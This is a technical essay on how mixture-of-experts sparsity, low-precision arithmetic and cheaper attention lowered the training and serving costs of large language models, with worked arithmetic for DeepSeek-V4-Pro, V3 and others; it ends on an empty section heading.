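### Smaller experts and the arithmetic of DeepSeek-V4-Pro

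Later changes to the design also aimed at a better model for the same computation. *DeepSeekMoE* (2024) proposes splitting each expert into several smaller ones and using proportionally more of them. A layer that uses 2 of 16 experts has 120 possible combinations. Splitting each expert into four lets the layer use 8 of 64, which gives about 4.4 billion combinations for the same arithmetic, so experts can specialise more narrowly. The design also includes shared experts that process every token. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) explains that these hold common knowledge that several routed experts would otherwise each have to learn.

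DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses both ideas. Each of its 61 layers has one shared expert and 384 routed experts, of which 6 run for a given token. Each expert consists of three matrices of 7,168 by 3,072 numbers, or about 66 million parameters. Together, the experts contain about 1.55 trillion of the model's 1.6 trillion parameters. A token passes through seven experts per layer, which together have 28 billion parameters across all the layers. The other roughly 21 billion of its 49 billion active parameters are in attention and other parts that every token uses.

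The model thus uses about 3% of its parameters per token, and a token needs roughly 1/33 of the multiplications it would need in a dense model of the same total size. At 6 operations per active parameter per token, and leaving out the extra cost of attention over long texts, its training took:

6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴, or about 10²⁵ operations

A dense model with 1.6 trillion parameters would have needed about 3.2 × 10²⁶ operations for the same tokens, roughly 33 times as many as V4-Pro. But a dense model with far fewer parameters might perform just as well as V4-Pro, so sparsity may have saved less training compute than that ratio suggests.

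Sparse models can also be harder to train. *DeepSeek-V4* describes sudden jumps in the training loss that always coincided with extreme values in the expert layers, and routing seemed to make them worse. Restarting from an earlier copy of the model helped only temporarily. DeepSeek stabilised training partly by separating the router's updates from the rest of the network's, though it does not fully understand why this works.

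### How much does sparsity save at equal quality?

A 2022 study by Clark and colleagues concluded that sparse models were more efficient than dense ones only up to a certain size, but it kept the amount of training data fixed. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues, 2025) varied the data as well, in more than 280 training runs, and found that sparse models save more compute as the compute budget and the number of experts grow. For a given budget, the best sparse model uses fewer active parameters than the best dense one and trains on more text. For 10²² operations, the paper's formula puts the best dense model at 18.8 billion parameters and 89 billion tokens, and the best 32-expert model at 12.2 billion active parameters and 137 billion tokens.

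In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, trained over 300 models to measure the saving. They defined efficiency leverage as the computation a dense model needs to reach a given loss divided by the computation a sparse model needs to reach the same loss. For a model that uses 3.1% of its experts per token, their fitted formula predicts a leverage of more than 7 at 10²² operations. To test this, they trained a sparse model with 0.85 billion active parameters and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. The sparse model finished with a slightly lower loss and did slightly better on benchmarks, but it had 17.5 billion parameters in total, so it needs nearly three times as much memory as the dense model.

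The size of individual experts mattered too, with the best results in a middle range, while shared experts made only a small difference.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training run was about a thousand times larger than the budget in that prediction. Tian and colleagues say leverage increases with the budget, so the saving at the frontier could be much greater than sevenfold if their formula holds that far outside the range they tested. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) suggests that adding experts can mainly change the constants in a scaling law rather than the exponents. In that case, a sparse model would keep the same proportional lead at any budget. *Optimal Expert-Attention Allocation in Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) found that the best share of computation for the experts, relative to attention, rises steadily as the budget grows. This supports giving experts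 a larger role in big models, but it doesn't measure the advantage of sparse models over dense ones.

All these figures count operations, but developers pay for chips and time. Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026) examine the difference at Amazon in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*. In their fitted formula, loss keeps falling as models become sparser, up to the edge of the tested range, where 98.5% of parameters are inactive for a given token. But a very sparse model spends more of its time moving data between chips and less on useful arithmetic. For a cluster of four servers running for five days, they calculated that designs with more than 96% of parameters inactive could not finish their planned training in time. The best design for the cluster was less sparse than the operation count suggests. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, at 97%, is close to that boundary, but the boundary depends on the cluster,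 and DeepSeek's was surely much larger.

### Why serving needs many users

Training suits sparse models because the batches are enormous. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on up to 94.4 million tokens at a time. Each token goes to one in 64 of the routed experts, so an expert receives about 1.5 million tokens per batch. During decode, each user contributes one token per pass. If routing is even and each token's experts are independent of the others', the chips' work depends on the number of users as follows:

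| Users in the batch | Routed experts read in each layer | Average tokens per routed expert |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% | 0.02 |
| 16 | 22% | 0.25 |
| 64 | 63% | 1 |
| 256 | 98% | 4 |
| 18,900 | 100% | 295 |

With one user, the chips read only the active parameters, about 1/33 of what they would read for a dense model of the same total size. With 256 users, they read nearly all the weights, so this advantage is gone. The sparse model still does far less arithmetic, but this saves little time because memory traffic now limits the speed. On an H100, larger batches stop improving efficiency at about 295 users for a dense model, but V4-Pro's routed experts need 64 times as many, or about 18,900, so only a very busy service gets the full benefit.

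The weights also take up memory even when they are not in use. DeepSeek stores the routed experts at 4 bits per parameter, but the model still needs about 800 GB, the entire memory of ten H100s. Du and colleagues warned in 2021 that sparse models need more devices, which raises the cost of serving, especially when traffic is low.

Spreading experts over many chips requires fast links between them. For every token, a V4-Pro layer may have to send a list of 7,168 numbers to six experts on other chips and collect six lists of the same length. Over 61 layers, this adds up to about 5 million numbers per token. Shazeer and colleagues had already faced this problem in training and made each expert large enough that its arithmetic took longer than the communication. DeepSeek wrote software that communicates and computes at the same time.

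Available memory can determine whether a sparse model is worth using. For 10²⁴ operations of training computation, the best choice under the formula of Ludziejewski and colleagues is a dense model if it must fit on a single 80 GB chip, but a model with 16 experts if eight such chips are available. At small sizes, though, a sparse model can outperform a dense one even with the same total number of parameters. They compared dense and sparse models with 1.1 billion total parameters, using the same amount of training computation for each. The sparse models were trained on more text and reached a lower loss. They also needed less arithmetic per token, by 36% with two experts and 61% with four.

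### What open models cost to use

Market prices give some idea of how these trade-offs work out in practice. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) collected the lowest available token prices for many models and calculated the cost of running each one on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Among open-weight models up to November 2025, mixture-of-experts models offered the best value at moderate and high cost, and their advantage grew with accuracy. Dense models were cheaper at the lowest accuracy but levelled off at an error rate of about 40%. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that experts need a minimum size to be useful, and that routing and communication overhead affects small models more.

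They warn against attributing the gap to the architecture. The mixture-of-experts models in their sample are often newer, and may have better data and post-training. Developers may also have stopped building large dense models for other reasons, which would leave only sparse models in the upper range. The prices do show that hosts can sell access to capable sparse models at competitive rates, so hosts can evidently get the traffic and hardware these models need.

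### Arrakis

The clearest case of a sparse model built for cheap serving is OpenAI's Arrakis, which failed. *OpenAI Dropped Work on New 'Arrakis' AI Model in Rare Setback* (Victor and Holmes, The Information, October 2023) reported that OpenAI began work on the model, code-named Arrakis, in late 2022, as ChatGPT became a sensation, to make the chatbot less expensive to run. Success would also have shown Microsoft, then negotiating a $10 billion investment, how quickly OpenAI could produce new models. By the middle of 2023, OpenAI had cancelled the launch because the model did not run as efficiently as expected. The news appears to have disappointed some Microsoft executives, according to Fortune (2023).

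The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly canceled "Arrakis", its more efficient GPT-4 level AI model* adds that the design was partly sparse and was supposed to match GPT-4. Sparsity worked in early tests but failed in the larger model, for reasons that remained unclear. After the team spent a month on adjustments, the leadership ended the project, and researchers turned to making a faster version of GPT-4. The Decoder attributes the cancellation to poor quality, whereas the original report begins with poor efficiency. Both could be true, since a model that must be larger to reach the required quality also costs more to run. The accounts rest on unnamed sources, and OpenAI has not published the design.

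### Which motive came first

Pressure to cut serving costs shaped Arrakis, but the technique it used was already more than five years old. The earlier papers mostly measure training, in hours, core-years, energy, and quality for a fixed amount of arithmetic. Mixture-of-experts also multiplies the memory a model needs, which would make it an odd choice if the main aim had been cheap serving. Fedus and colleagues distilled their sparse models into dense ones up to 99% smaller, which kept only about 30% of the gain in quality. They would have had little reason to accept that loss if the sparse models had been convenient to serve.

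Some early work also considered serving. Shazeer and colleagues tested their method on production data from Google's translation service, where the sparse model needed less than half the arithmetic of the existing one. Lepikhin and colleagues mention efficiency in both training and inference, and Du and colleagues chose two experts per token as a compromise between quality and the cost of training and serving. So by 2021, serving influenced details of the design. But Google's researchers had enough reason to build mixture-of-experts models for training alone, because the same arithmetic saving applied there.

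Serving probably matters more to the decision to adopt the technique. When Ludziejewski and colleagues count the compute needed to serve 100 billion tokens as well as the compute for training, sparse models overtake dense ones at smaller sizes than when they count training alone. A developer that expects heavy traffic therefore has another reason to choose a sparse model. That choice can also improve the model, because the developer can use the compute saved in training for more parameters or more data. DeepSeek and other developers of the strongest open models have done this.

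## How did low-precision arithmetic move from serving into training?

Chips can do arithmetic faster and with less energy on numbers with fewer bits. In 2015 Google began using a chip built around 8-bit integers to cut the cost of serving. DeepSeek trained one of the strongest open models of 2024 mostly in 8 bits, and NVIDIA has since trained a smaller model mostly in 4. Serving came first, but some of the methods came from researchers who had been working on low-precision formats specifically to speed up training.

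### Google's first TPU

Voice search, for which Hinton and colleagues tested distillation, also led Google to design its own chip. Jouppi, Young and colleagues (2017) write in *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* that Google had discussed special hardware since 2006, but had always concluded that the few suitable applications could run almost for free on spare capacity. It changed its mind in 2013, when it projected that its data centres would have to double if people used voice search for three minutes a day, with neural networks recognising their speech. Doubling them with conventional processors would have been very expensive.

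Google therefore started an urgent project to build a chip for inference and bought graphics chips (GPUs) for training. It aimed for ten times the cost-performance of GPUs, and designed, built and deployed the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) in 15 months. The chip's core is a grid of 65,536 units that each multiply two 8-bit integers and add the result to a running total. Multiplying 8-bit integers can take a sixth of the energy and chip area needed for 16-bit floating-point numbers, and for addition the savings are 13-fold in energy and 38-fold in area. When both inputs had 16 bits, the TPU ran at a quarter of its full speed. On Google's production neural networks, it was on average 15 to 30 times as fast as the GPUs and CPUs of its time.

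Few techniques originated as clearly in serving costs as low-precision arithmetic. Google built the first TPU to run networks that it had already trained on other hardware. The chip was also useful at the frontier, since one of the six networks in a study of it came from AlphaGo, the program that beat a human champion at Go.

### Rounding with a scale factor

To quantize a list of numbers, software finds the largest absolute value, maps it to the largest available integer, and rounds every other number to the nearest step. With b bits, the scale factor s and the stored integer q are

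s = max|x| / (2ᵇ⁻¹ − 1) and q = round(x / s)

and multiplying s by q recovers an approximation of x. Suppose a list of weights runs from −1 to 1 and one of them is 0.37. In 8 bits, the integers run from −127 to 127. Since 0.37 × 127 is 46.99, the software stores 47, which stands for 47/127, or 0.370. In 4 bits, the integers run only from −7 to 7. Now 0.37 × 7 is 2.59, so the software stores 3, which stands for 3/7, or 0.429. The error is about 16% of the weight.

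The chip can multiply two quantized lists without converting them back first. It multiplies and adds the integers, then applies both scale factors once at the end:

Σᵢ aᵢ · bᵢ ≈ s_a · s_b · Σᵢ q_aᵢ · q_bᵢ

Memory traffic usually limits decoding speed, so storing weights in 4 bits instead of 16 can make decoding up to four times as fast for a single user, even on a chip without 4-bit arithmetic. Gschwind adds that smaller weights fit on fewer chips and that many chips do more operations per second on lower-precision numbers.

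### Outliers and block scales

A single large number can ruin the precision of everything that shares its scale factor. If the list above also contained the value 20, the steps would be 20 times as wide:

| How 0.37 is stored | Largest value in the list is 1 | Largest value in the list is 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 0.370 | 0.315 |
| 4 bits | 0.429 | 0 |

Such outliers are common in large language models, especially in the activations, the intermediate results that pass from layer to layer. Some of the most disruptive ones appear only in large models, so a method that works in a small experiment may fail on a full-size model.

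The usual remedy is to divide the numbers into blocks and give each block its own scale, so that an outlier affects only the other numbers in its block. Smaller blocks are more accurate but need more scales. With an 8-bit scale for every 32 numbers, a 4-bit format uses 4.25 bits per number, and with one for every 16 it uses 4.5. Software can calculate the scales for the weights in advance, because weights don't change during serving. Activations depend on the prompt, so Gschwind recommends calculating their scales as the model runs.

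### Rounding after training or during it

Post-training quantization rounds the weights of a finished model. It is quick and needs no further training. One such method, GPTQ, compresses large models to 3 or 4 bits per weight with little loss of accuracy, but rounding to fewer bits can noticeably reduce accuracy.

Quantization-aware training lets the model adapt to rounding. The optimiser keeps a precise master copy of each weight, and the software rounds that copy every time the network uses it, so the training loss includes the effect of the rounding. The master copy is necessary because one training step changes a weight only slightly. In the 4-bit example, the available values are 0.143 apart, so a change of 0.0001 would disappear if the software stored only the rounded weight. The master copy accumulates these changes until the weight rounds to the next value. Rounding has a slope of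 zero almost everywhere, which would leave the backward pass with no signal, so the software uses the straight-through estimator, which calculates the corrections as if the rounding had not happened.

Quantization-aware training mainly makes a model cheaper to serve. Training itself becomes cheaper only if the chip does its multiplications in low precision in both the forward and backward passes.

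### Formats designed for training

The backward pass handles numbers of very different sizes, so floating-point formats suit it better than integers. A floating-point number uses some bits for an exponent, which sets its rough size, and the others for a sign and a mantissa, which sets its digits. The two main 8-bit (FP8) variants are E4M3, with four exponent bits and three mantissa bits, and E5M2, with five and two, which gives it a wider range but less precision. The common 4-bit variant, E2M1, can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6 and their negatives. If the largest weight in the earlier example is scaled to 6, 0.37 is rounded to 0.333.

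Early FP8 training used E4M3 for the forward pass and E5M2 for the backward pass. Serving a finished model involves no backward pass, so this split must have come from people who wanted faster training. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) cites a 2019 example of the split and other low-precision training research from 2017, years before large language models had a mass market. NVIDIA's software had also supported FP8 training for some time before DeepSeek used it, according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025). The 8-bit integer is therefore the format with the clearest roots in serving, and one company carried it over into training.

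### Character.AI trains in the format it serves

Character.AI runs a consumer service in which people chat with invented characters. Noam Shazeer, first author of the 2017 mixture-of-experts paper, founded it with Daniel de Freitas. In 2024 the company said it was answering more than 20,000 queries a second, about a fifth of the request volume of Google Search, and that its serving costs had fallen by a factor of 33 since late 2022. Several techniques contributed, including shrinking the KV cache to less than a twentieth of its former size.

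Character.AI trained its models directly in 8-bit integers. This made training more efficient and removed the risk that rounding introduced only at serving time would change a model's behavior. Blockchain.News reports that the company's Kaiju models have 13, 34 and 110 billion parameters, and that the company claims they trained up to 30% faster with accuracy matching BF16, the usual 16-bit training format. The company had an interest in presenting its engineering well, and its claim is not a controlled comparison that others can check.

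Serving considerations also influenced other parts of the system. Colfax Research describes attention software for Character.AI's servers that works partly in 8-bit integers. Character.AI also chose a compact form of attention before pretraining, after finding that it did little harm to user engagement, according to ZenML's *LLMOps database*. Blockchain.News notes that this design can lower scores on some tests of general ability, which the company accepted for its particular product. Squinch, however, was purely a training method, which Shazeer developed to compress the corrections that chips exchange during training to 6 bits per number, according to Blockchain.News' *Character.ai Unveils Efficient Techniques for Large-Scale Pretraining*.

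This is the most direct case of a serving format moving into training, but it did not last at Character.AI. In August 2024 Google licensed the company's research and hired 32 of its researchers, including the whole pretraining team. Character.AI said it would make greater use of other developers' models alongside its own (quoted in Willison 2024). According to AMD's case study of its own chips, one of Character.AI's production systems now runs Alibaba's Qwen3-235B in FP8. The researchers may have taken integer training with them to Google, but the developers of the leading open models went on to use floating point.

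### DeepSeek-V3 in 8 bits

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, using FP8 for all three matrix multiplications that each linear layer needs in training, one in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. It kept the more sensitive parts, including attention, the router and the master weights, in 16 or 32 bits. The model has 671 billion parameters, of which it uses 37 billion per token. In DeepSeek's own tests, it was comparable to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the leading closed models of 2024.

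DeepSeek used E4M3 throughout, which gave it an extra bit of precision in the backward pass. It made up for the format's narrower range by scaling numbers in small blocks, with one scale for every 128 activations of the same token and one for every 128-by-128 square of weights. When DeepSeek also applied square blocks to the backward pass, the training of a 16-billion-parameter test model diverged after about 300 billion tokens. DeepSeek suspects this happened because some tokens produce much larger gradients than others, while a square block forces 128 tokens to share one scale.

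Multiplying two long lists of numbers requires adding up thousands of products, but NVIDIA's H800 kept only about 14 bits of the running total when it worked in FP8. In a test with lists of 4,096 numbers, the error reached nearly 2%. DeepSeek's software therefore moved the partial sum to 32-bit storage after every 128 products.

To measure how much FP8 training reduces quality, DeepSeek trained two smaller models in both FP8 and BF16. One had 16 billion parameters and trained on 1.33 trillion tokens, and the other had 230 billion and trained on about 0.9 trillion. The loss differed by less than 0.25% in both cases, which is within the normal variation between runs. DeepSeek did not repeat the full run in BF16, so the conclusion that FP8 had an equally small effect on the 671-billion-parameter model is an extrapolation.

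The saving is also uncertain. DeepSeek says FP8 doubles the speed of the multiplications in theory. V3's pretraining took 2.66 million GPU-hours. If FP8 had doubled the speed of the whole run, it would have saved 2.66 million GPU-hours compared with BF16, worth about $5.3 million at DeepSeek's assumed rent of $2 an hour. The real saving must have been smaller, since attention stayed in higher precision. A developer can spend that saving on more training, so FP8 could plausibly lead to better models as well as cheaper ones.

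*To FP8 and Back Again* (2024) takes DeepSeek's success as a sign that earlier FP8 methods were not stable enough to save money, arguing that DeepSeek would otherwise not have needed to write its own low-level software. It also warns that a method can match BF16 on familiar models and settings but fail on others. FP8 has nonetheless caught on. NVIDIA called FP8 training "widely adopted" in 2025, though it sells the chips and benefits from that impression.

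### NVIDIA's 4-bit pretraining

NVIDIA then trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, mostly in 4-bit precision. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) calls this the longest publicly documented 4-bit training run at the time. NVFP4, NVIDIA's own format, uses an 8-bit scale factor for every 16 numbers and another for the whole matrix.

Block scales alone were not enough, and training diverged when every linear layer used 4 bits. NVIDIA kept 16% of the linear layers in BF16, mostly near the end of the network, and added three techniques:

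- A random Hadamard transform mixes the numbers in a block so that an outlier spreads over all of them. A block with one value of 16 and fifteen zeros turns into sixteen values of 4 or −4, which are much easier to store in 4 bits. Applying the same transform to both inputs of a multiplication leaves the exact product unchanged.
- The weights have one scale for each square of 16 by 16 numbers. The backward pass reads the weight matrix by columns instead of rows, and with scales along the rows only, it would work with slightly different weights from those in the forward pass.
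- Stochastic rounding chooses at random between the two nearest values. It rounds 2.2 down to 2 in 80% of cases and up to 3 in the other 20%, so errors in the corrections average out instead of always pushing the same way.

Removing any one of these made the 12-billion-parameter model worse, although small models often trained well without them. For comparison, NVIDIA trained the same model in FP8. The loss of the 4-bit model was less than 1% higher for most of the run, and slightly more than 1.5% higher at the end. The average scores on benchmarks were close:

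| Type of task | FP8 | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 68.99 | 69.82 |
| Mathematics | 86.20 | 86.88 |
| Multilingual | 77.93 | 80.24 |
| Programming | 59.52 | 56.67 |
| Common sense | 77.29 | 76.75 |

NVIDIA suspects that the drop in programming is partly noise, and the gains in other rows may be noise too. Loss is the more sensitive measure, and a 1.5% gap is not negligible. Under the scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues, loss is roughly proportional to training compute raised to the power −0.05, so closing the gap would take about 35% more compute. Later scaling laws that assume a minimum possible loss imply a larger increase. NVIDIA found that switching to BF16 for the last part of training reduced the gap.

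The company's newest chips multiply 4-bit numbers at a peak rate two to three times that of FP8, but the study examined accuracy, not running time. If multiplications took 70% of the training time and became three times as fast, the whole run would be 1.9 times as fast. Other published experiments are smaller. *TetraJet-v2* (2025) trained models of about 70 to 370 million parameters on up to 212 billion tokens, and *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) used 60 billion tokens. Outliers get worse as models grow, so none of these runs can establish that 4-bit pretraining would work as well for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

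### DeepSeek-V4's 4-bit experts

DeepSeek was more cautious with 4-bit weights in V4, introducing them through quantization-aware training after pretraining. V4-Pro had already trained on 33 trillion tokens and the smaller V4-Flash on 32 trillion. This time the stated reason was serving, as DeepSeek wanted to speed up the deployed model and reduce its memory traffic.

The method applies mainly to the experts. The software rounds the 32-bit master weights to FP4 and then converts them to FP8, so DeepSeek could reuse its existing training code. The second conversion loses no precision, because FP8 has enough extra range to absorb the scale factors of the small 4-bit blocks. The arithmetic is still 8-bit, so multiplications in this stage of training are no faster. The 4-bit weights help when the model generates text, either for users or in reinforcement learning rollouts. LMSYS (2026) has also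 built support for 4-bit rollouts into open training software.

DeepSeek also uses FP4 in the part of attention that selects which earlier tokens to read. It stores the resulting scores in 16 bits instead of 32, which doubles the speed of the selection while keeping 99.7% of the same entries. The 99.7% figure measures only the selection step, not the accuracy lost by rounding the experts.

Storing its experts in FP4 instead of 8 bits lets V4-Pro fit in the memory of about ten H100s rather than twenty. It has 2.4 times as many parameters as V3 but needs only about a fifth more memory than V3 does at 8 bits per parameter. A technique for cheaper serving can thus make it practical to offer a much larger model. *DeepSeek-V4* credits FP4 with saving memory and computation, but it is unclear whether the format influenced the choice of model size. FP4 does not yet speed up the arithmetic, because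 today's chips multiply FP4 by FP8 no faster than FP8 by FP8. Future hardware could in theory do this a third more efficiently.

### Long training makes later rounding more costly

*Scaling Laws for Precision* (Kumar et al., 2024) found that post-training quantization does more damage the longer a model has trained. Past a certain point, extra training data can make the quantized model worse. This is likely because a heavily trained network stores more information in each weight, so it tolerates less rounding error.

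This creates a conflict between two ways of saving on serving. A developer that expects many users has reason to train a small model on a very large amount of text, because a small model is cheaper to run. NVIDIA's 12-billion-parameter model, for example, was trained on more than 800 tokens per parameter. But such a model also loses the most quality if the developer then rounds its weights to cut costs further.

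Later work suggests that the problem is much smaller when the model trains with rounding already applied. Frantar, Evci and colleagues (2025) found in *Compression Scaling Laws* that quantization during pretraining acts like a constant multiplier on parameter count. If a format's multiplier were 0.9, a model with 100 billion parameters would perform like an unquantized one with 90 billion, and the proportion would be the same at other sizes. A developer can then compare that loss with the saving from using the format.

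The adaptation can also be short. *SiLQ* (Esser, McKinstry and colleagues) added quantization-aware training for less than 0.1% of the total training budget and outperformed the leading published quantization methods by large margins on several benchmarks. In other experiments, accuracy was highest when this phase followed ordinary training, and DeepSeek also placed it there in V4.

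## Did cheaper attention and faster decoding make longer reasoning possible?

Reasoning models write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, and with ordinary attention each token takes more computation to generate than the one before. Researchers reduced that computation mainly to speed up decoding, but without that reduction long reasoning would have been very expensive to serve. Most of these attention methods change what the model computes, so they can lower its quality. Speculative decoding speeds up generation without changing the model's output distribution.

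### What a long text costs in memory

In every layer, attention turns each token into a query, a key and a value, all short lists of numbers. The model compares the new token's query q with the key k of every token so far, and mixes their values v according to how well they match:

output = Σₛ aₛ · vₛ, with aₛ = exp(q · kₛ / √d) / Σᵣ exp(q · kᵣ / √d)

Here d is the length of the lists. A layer does this many times in parallel, in units called heads, and in the original design each head has its own keys and values. Those of earlier tokens never change, so reading them from the KV cache gives the same result as computing them again. The cache takes up

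2 × layers × KV heads × head width × bytes per number × tokens

where the 2 counts keys and values. A model with 60 layers, 64 heads of width 128 and 2 bytes per number needs about 2 MB for every token. The table shows how much it needs for one conversation of 100,000 tokens if the heads share keys and values, or if it stores the compressed form that DeepSeek introduced in 2024.

| What the model stores | Per token | At 100,000 tokens | Time to read at 3.35 TB a second |
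|---|---|---|---|
| 64 KV heads | 1,966 kB | 197 GB | 59 ms |
| 8 KV heads | 246 kB | 25 GB | 7 ms |
| DeepSeek's compressed form | 69 kB | 6.9 GB | 2 ms |
| 1 KV head | 31 kB | 3 GB | 1 ms |

With 64 KV heads, a single user would fill the memory of more than two H100s.

Attention can be made faster without changing its result. *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022), which came mainly from Stanford, processes the text in small blocks so that the chip never writes the full table of attention scores to its main memory. It was meant to speed up training on longer texts, and GPT-2 trained about three times as fast with it as with a widely used implementation. But FlashAttention doesn't shrink the KV cache, which is the main problem in decoding long texts.

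### Sharing keys and values

Shazeer (2019) addressed that problem in *Fast Transformer Decoding*. He observed that reloading keys and values slows decoding but not training. In his multi-query attention, each head keeps its own queries, but all heads share one set of keys and values. On a translation task, the decoder's time per output token fell from 46 to 3.8 microseconds, while training time per token fell only from 13.2 to 13.0 microseconds. The BLEU score, a standard measure of translation quality out of 100, went from 27.7 to 27.5. The method offered almost no benefit for training, so the motive was clearly the cost of running the model. Google used it in PaLM, its largest language model of 2022, with 540 billion parameters.

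Later tests showed a larger loss of quality. For its V2 report (2024), DeepSeek trained three 7-billion-parameter models on 1.33 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the model with separate keys and values for each head scored 45.2. The model with 8 sets of keys and values scored 41.2, and the model with one set scored 37.9.

Using 8 sets, each shared by a group of heads, is known as grouped-query attention. Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023) at Google proposed it in *GQA* as a compromise, and showed how to convert an existing model with about 5% of its original training compute. They tested a large T5 model on summarisation, translation and question answering:

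| Attention in T5-XXL | Time per sample | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Separate keys and values | 1.51 s | 47.2 |
| 8 groups | 0.28 s | 47.1 |
| One shared set | 0.24 s | 46.6 |

Here grouping barely reduced quality, while in DeepSeek's test it lowered the score by four points. The difference may come from the tasks or from the training, since Ainslie and colleagues converted a finished model and DeepSeek trained each of its models from scratch. Meta used grouped-query attention in its largest Llama 2 model and all of Llama 3, so developers evidently found the loss acceptable. Gschwind describes other ways to shrink a finished model's cache, such as discarding less relevant entries or storing entries in fewer bits, but these also reduce accuracy somewhat.

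### DeepSeek's latent attention

DeepSeek-V2 introduced multi-head latent attention, which stores one short summary of each token per layer and derives the keys and values of all heads from it. If h is the layer's representation of a token, the model computes

c = W · h, then kᵢ = Uᵢ · c and vᵢ = Vᵢ · c for each head i

and keeps only c, which has 512 numbers, plus 64 numbers that encode the token's position. It never has to write out the full keys, because q · (Uᵢ · c) equals (Uᵢᵀ · q) · c. The chip can transform the query once and compare it directly with the stored summaries. The price is extra arithmetic, since each head now works with lists of 512 numbers instead of 128, but chips have arithmetic to spare when they decode.

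DeepSeek reported that latent attention worked slightly better than giving each head its own keys and values. In a test with models of about 250 billion parameters, latent attention stored 34,600 numbers per token instead of 860,200 and scored 59.0 on MMLU instead of 57.5. It also scored higher on the other three tests. Compared with DeepSeek's earlier 67-billion-parameter model, V2 had a KV cache 93.3% smaller and could generate up to 5.76 times as many tokens a second, although its mixture-of-experts design contributed to the speed. If DeepSeek's tests are right, a technique for cutting serving costs also slightly improved the model, but the comparison comes from the company that invented the technique.

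DeepSeek was already using latent attention before it built R1, the open reasoning model it released in January 2025. R1 could write up to 32,768 tokens per answer in DeepSeek's tests. It has the same architecture as V3, with 61 layers and 128 heads of width 128. If every head had its own keys and values at 2 bytes per number, storing them for a single answer of that length would take 131 GB of memory. Latent attention reduces this to 2.3 GB. Reinforcement learning requires many such answers at once, so R1's training would hardly have been practical with the original form of attention. Latent attention wasn't the only solution, though, since having the heads share keys and values in 8 groups would have reduced the memory to about 8 GB.

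### Choosing which tokens to read

A smaller cache still grows with the text, and the model still reads all of it for every new token. In V3.2, which DeepSeek first released as an experimental version in September 2025, a small component quickly scores each earlier token for relevance. The main attention then reads only the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores. DeepSeek converted V3.1 to this design by training it on about 945 billion more tokens. The results were mostly similar to V3.1's. The mathematics score on AIME 2025 rose from 88.4 to 89.3, and the science score on GPQA-Diamond fell from 80.7 to 79.9. DeepSeek attributed some of the losses to shorter reasoning. It cut its API prices by more than half with the release.

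This sparse attention saves reading and arithmetic, but the cache is no smaller, because any token might be relevant later. DeepSeek-V4 therefore combines selection with compression. Its layers alternate between two types. The first, compressed sparse attention, works as follows in V4-Pro:

1. It merges the keys and values of every 4 tokens into one entry, using weights that it learned in training. Neighbouring entries overlap, so each draws on 8 tokens.
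2. The indexer compares the new token with every entry, using short lists of 4-bit numbers.
3. The main attention reads the 1,024 entries with the highest scores.
4. It also reads the last 128 tokens in full, because nearby words usually matter most.

The second type, heavily compressed attention, merges every 128 tokens into one entry and reads all the entries. At a million tokens, a layer of the first type holds 250,000 entries and reads 1,024 of them, while a layer of the second type holds about 7,800 and reads them all. The indexer still scores all 250,000 entries in the first type, so the work per token keeps growing with the length of the text, though much more slowly.

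*DeepSeek-V4* estimates that, with a context of a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% of the operations per token that V3.2 does and 10% of the KV cache. The smaller V4-Flash needs 10% of the operations and 7% of the cache. V4-Pro's cache is about 2% of the size that ordinary grouped-query attention with 8 sets of keys and values would require. In a model with 61 layers, that is about 5 GB for a million tokens instead of 250 GB.

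These are counts of operations and bytes, not measured speeds. The advantage also depends on prompt length. With a very short prompt, attention takes little compute, so V4-Pro, with 49 billion active parameters, may need more compute per token than V3.2, with 37 billion.

### Does V4 reason better because attention is cheaper?

DeepSeek argues that the growing cost of attention limits how much a model can gain from test-time compute, the computation it spends on an answer after training. It says that V4's efficiency makes further scaling of test-time compute more feasible. V4-Pro has three levels of reasoning effort, which DeepSeek tested with increasingly large context windows:

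| Test | No reasoning, 8K tokens | High, 128K tokens | Max, 384K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMMT Feb. 2026 (mathematics) | 31.7 | 94.0 | 95.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 56.8 | 89.8 | 93.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 7.7 | 34.5 | 37.7 |
| Apex (very hard mathematics) | 0.4 | 27.4 | 38.3 |
| SimpleQA-Verified (facts) | 45.0 | 46.2 | 57.9 |

Most of the improvement comes with the step from no reasoning to high effort, for which a 128,000-token window was enough. V3.2 already supported that length, so this step did not require V4's new attention. The step from high to max effort is better evidence for DeepSeek's claim. It adds 1 to 4 points on three of these tests and about 11 on the other two. But max effort also uses a weaker penalty for long answers in training and a different prompt for mathematics, so the larger window may not explain the whole gain. DeepSeek did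 not train a version of V4 with the old attention for comparison.

DeepSeek reports that V4-Pro scores higher than V3.2 as test-time compute increases, and that it also uses its tokens more efficiently on Humanity's Last Exam. V4-Pro is a larger model with newer training data, so these scores don't isolate the effect of attention. But the new design clearly lets the same chips hold more long answers at once. With a tenth of the cache per million-token conversation, a developer could run about ten times as many in the same memory.

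*DeepSeek-V4* reports that the model's ability to retrieve a specific item from its context is stable up to 128,000 tokens and then declines. At a million tokens, V4-Pro scored 83.5 on MRCR, a retrieval test, compared with 76.3 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 92.9 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

### V4.1-Flash and the 890-byte token

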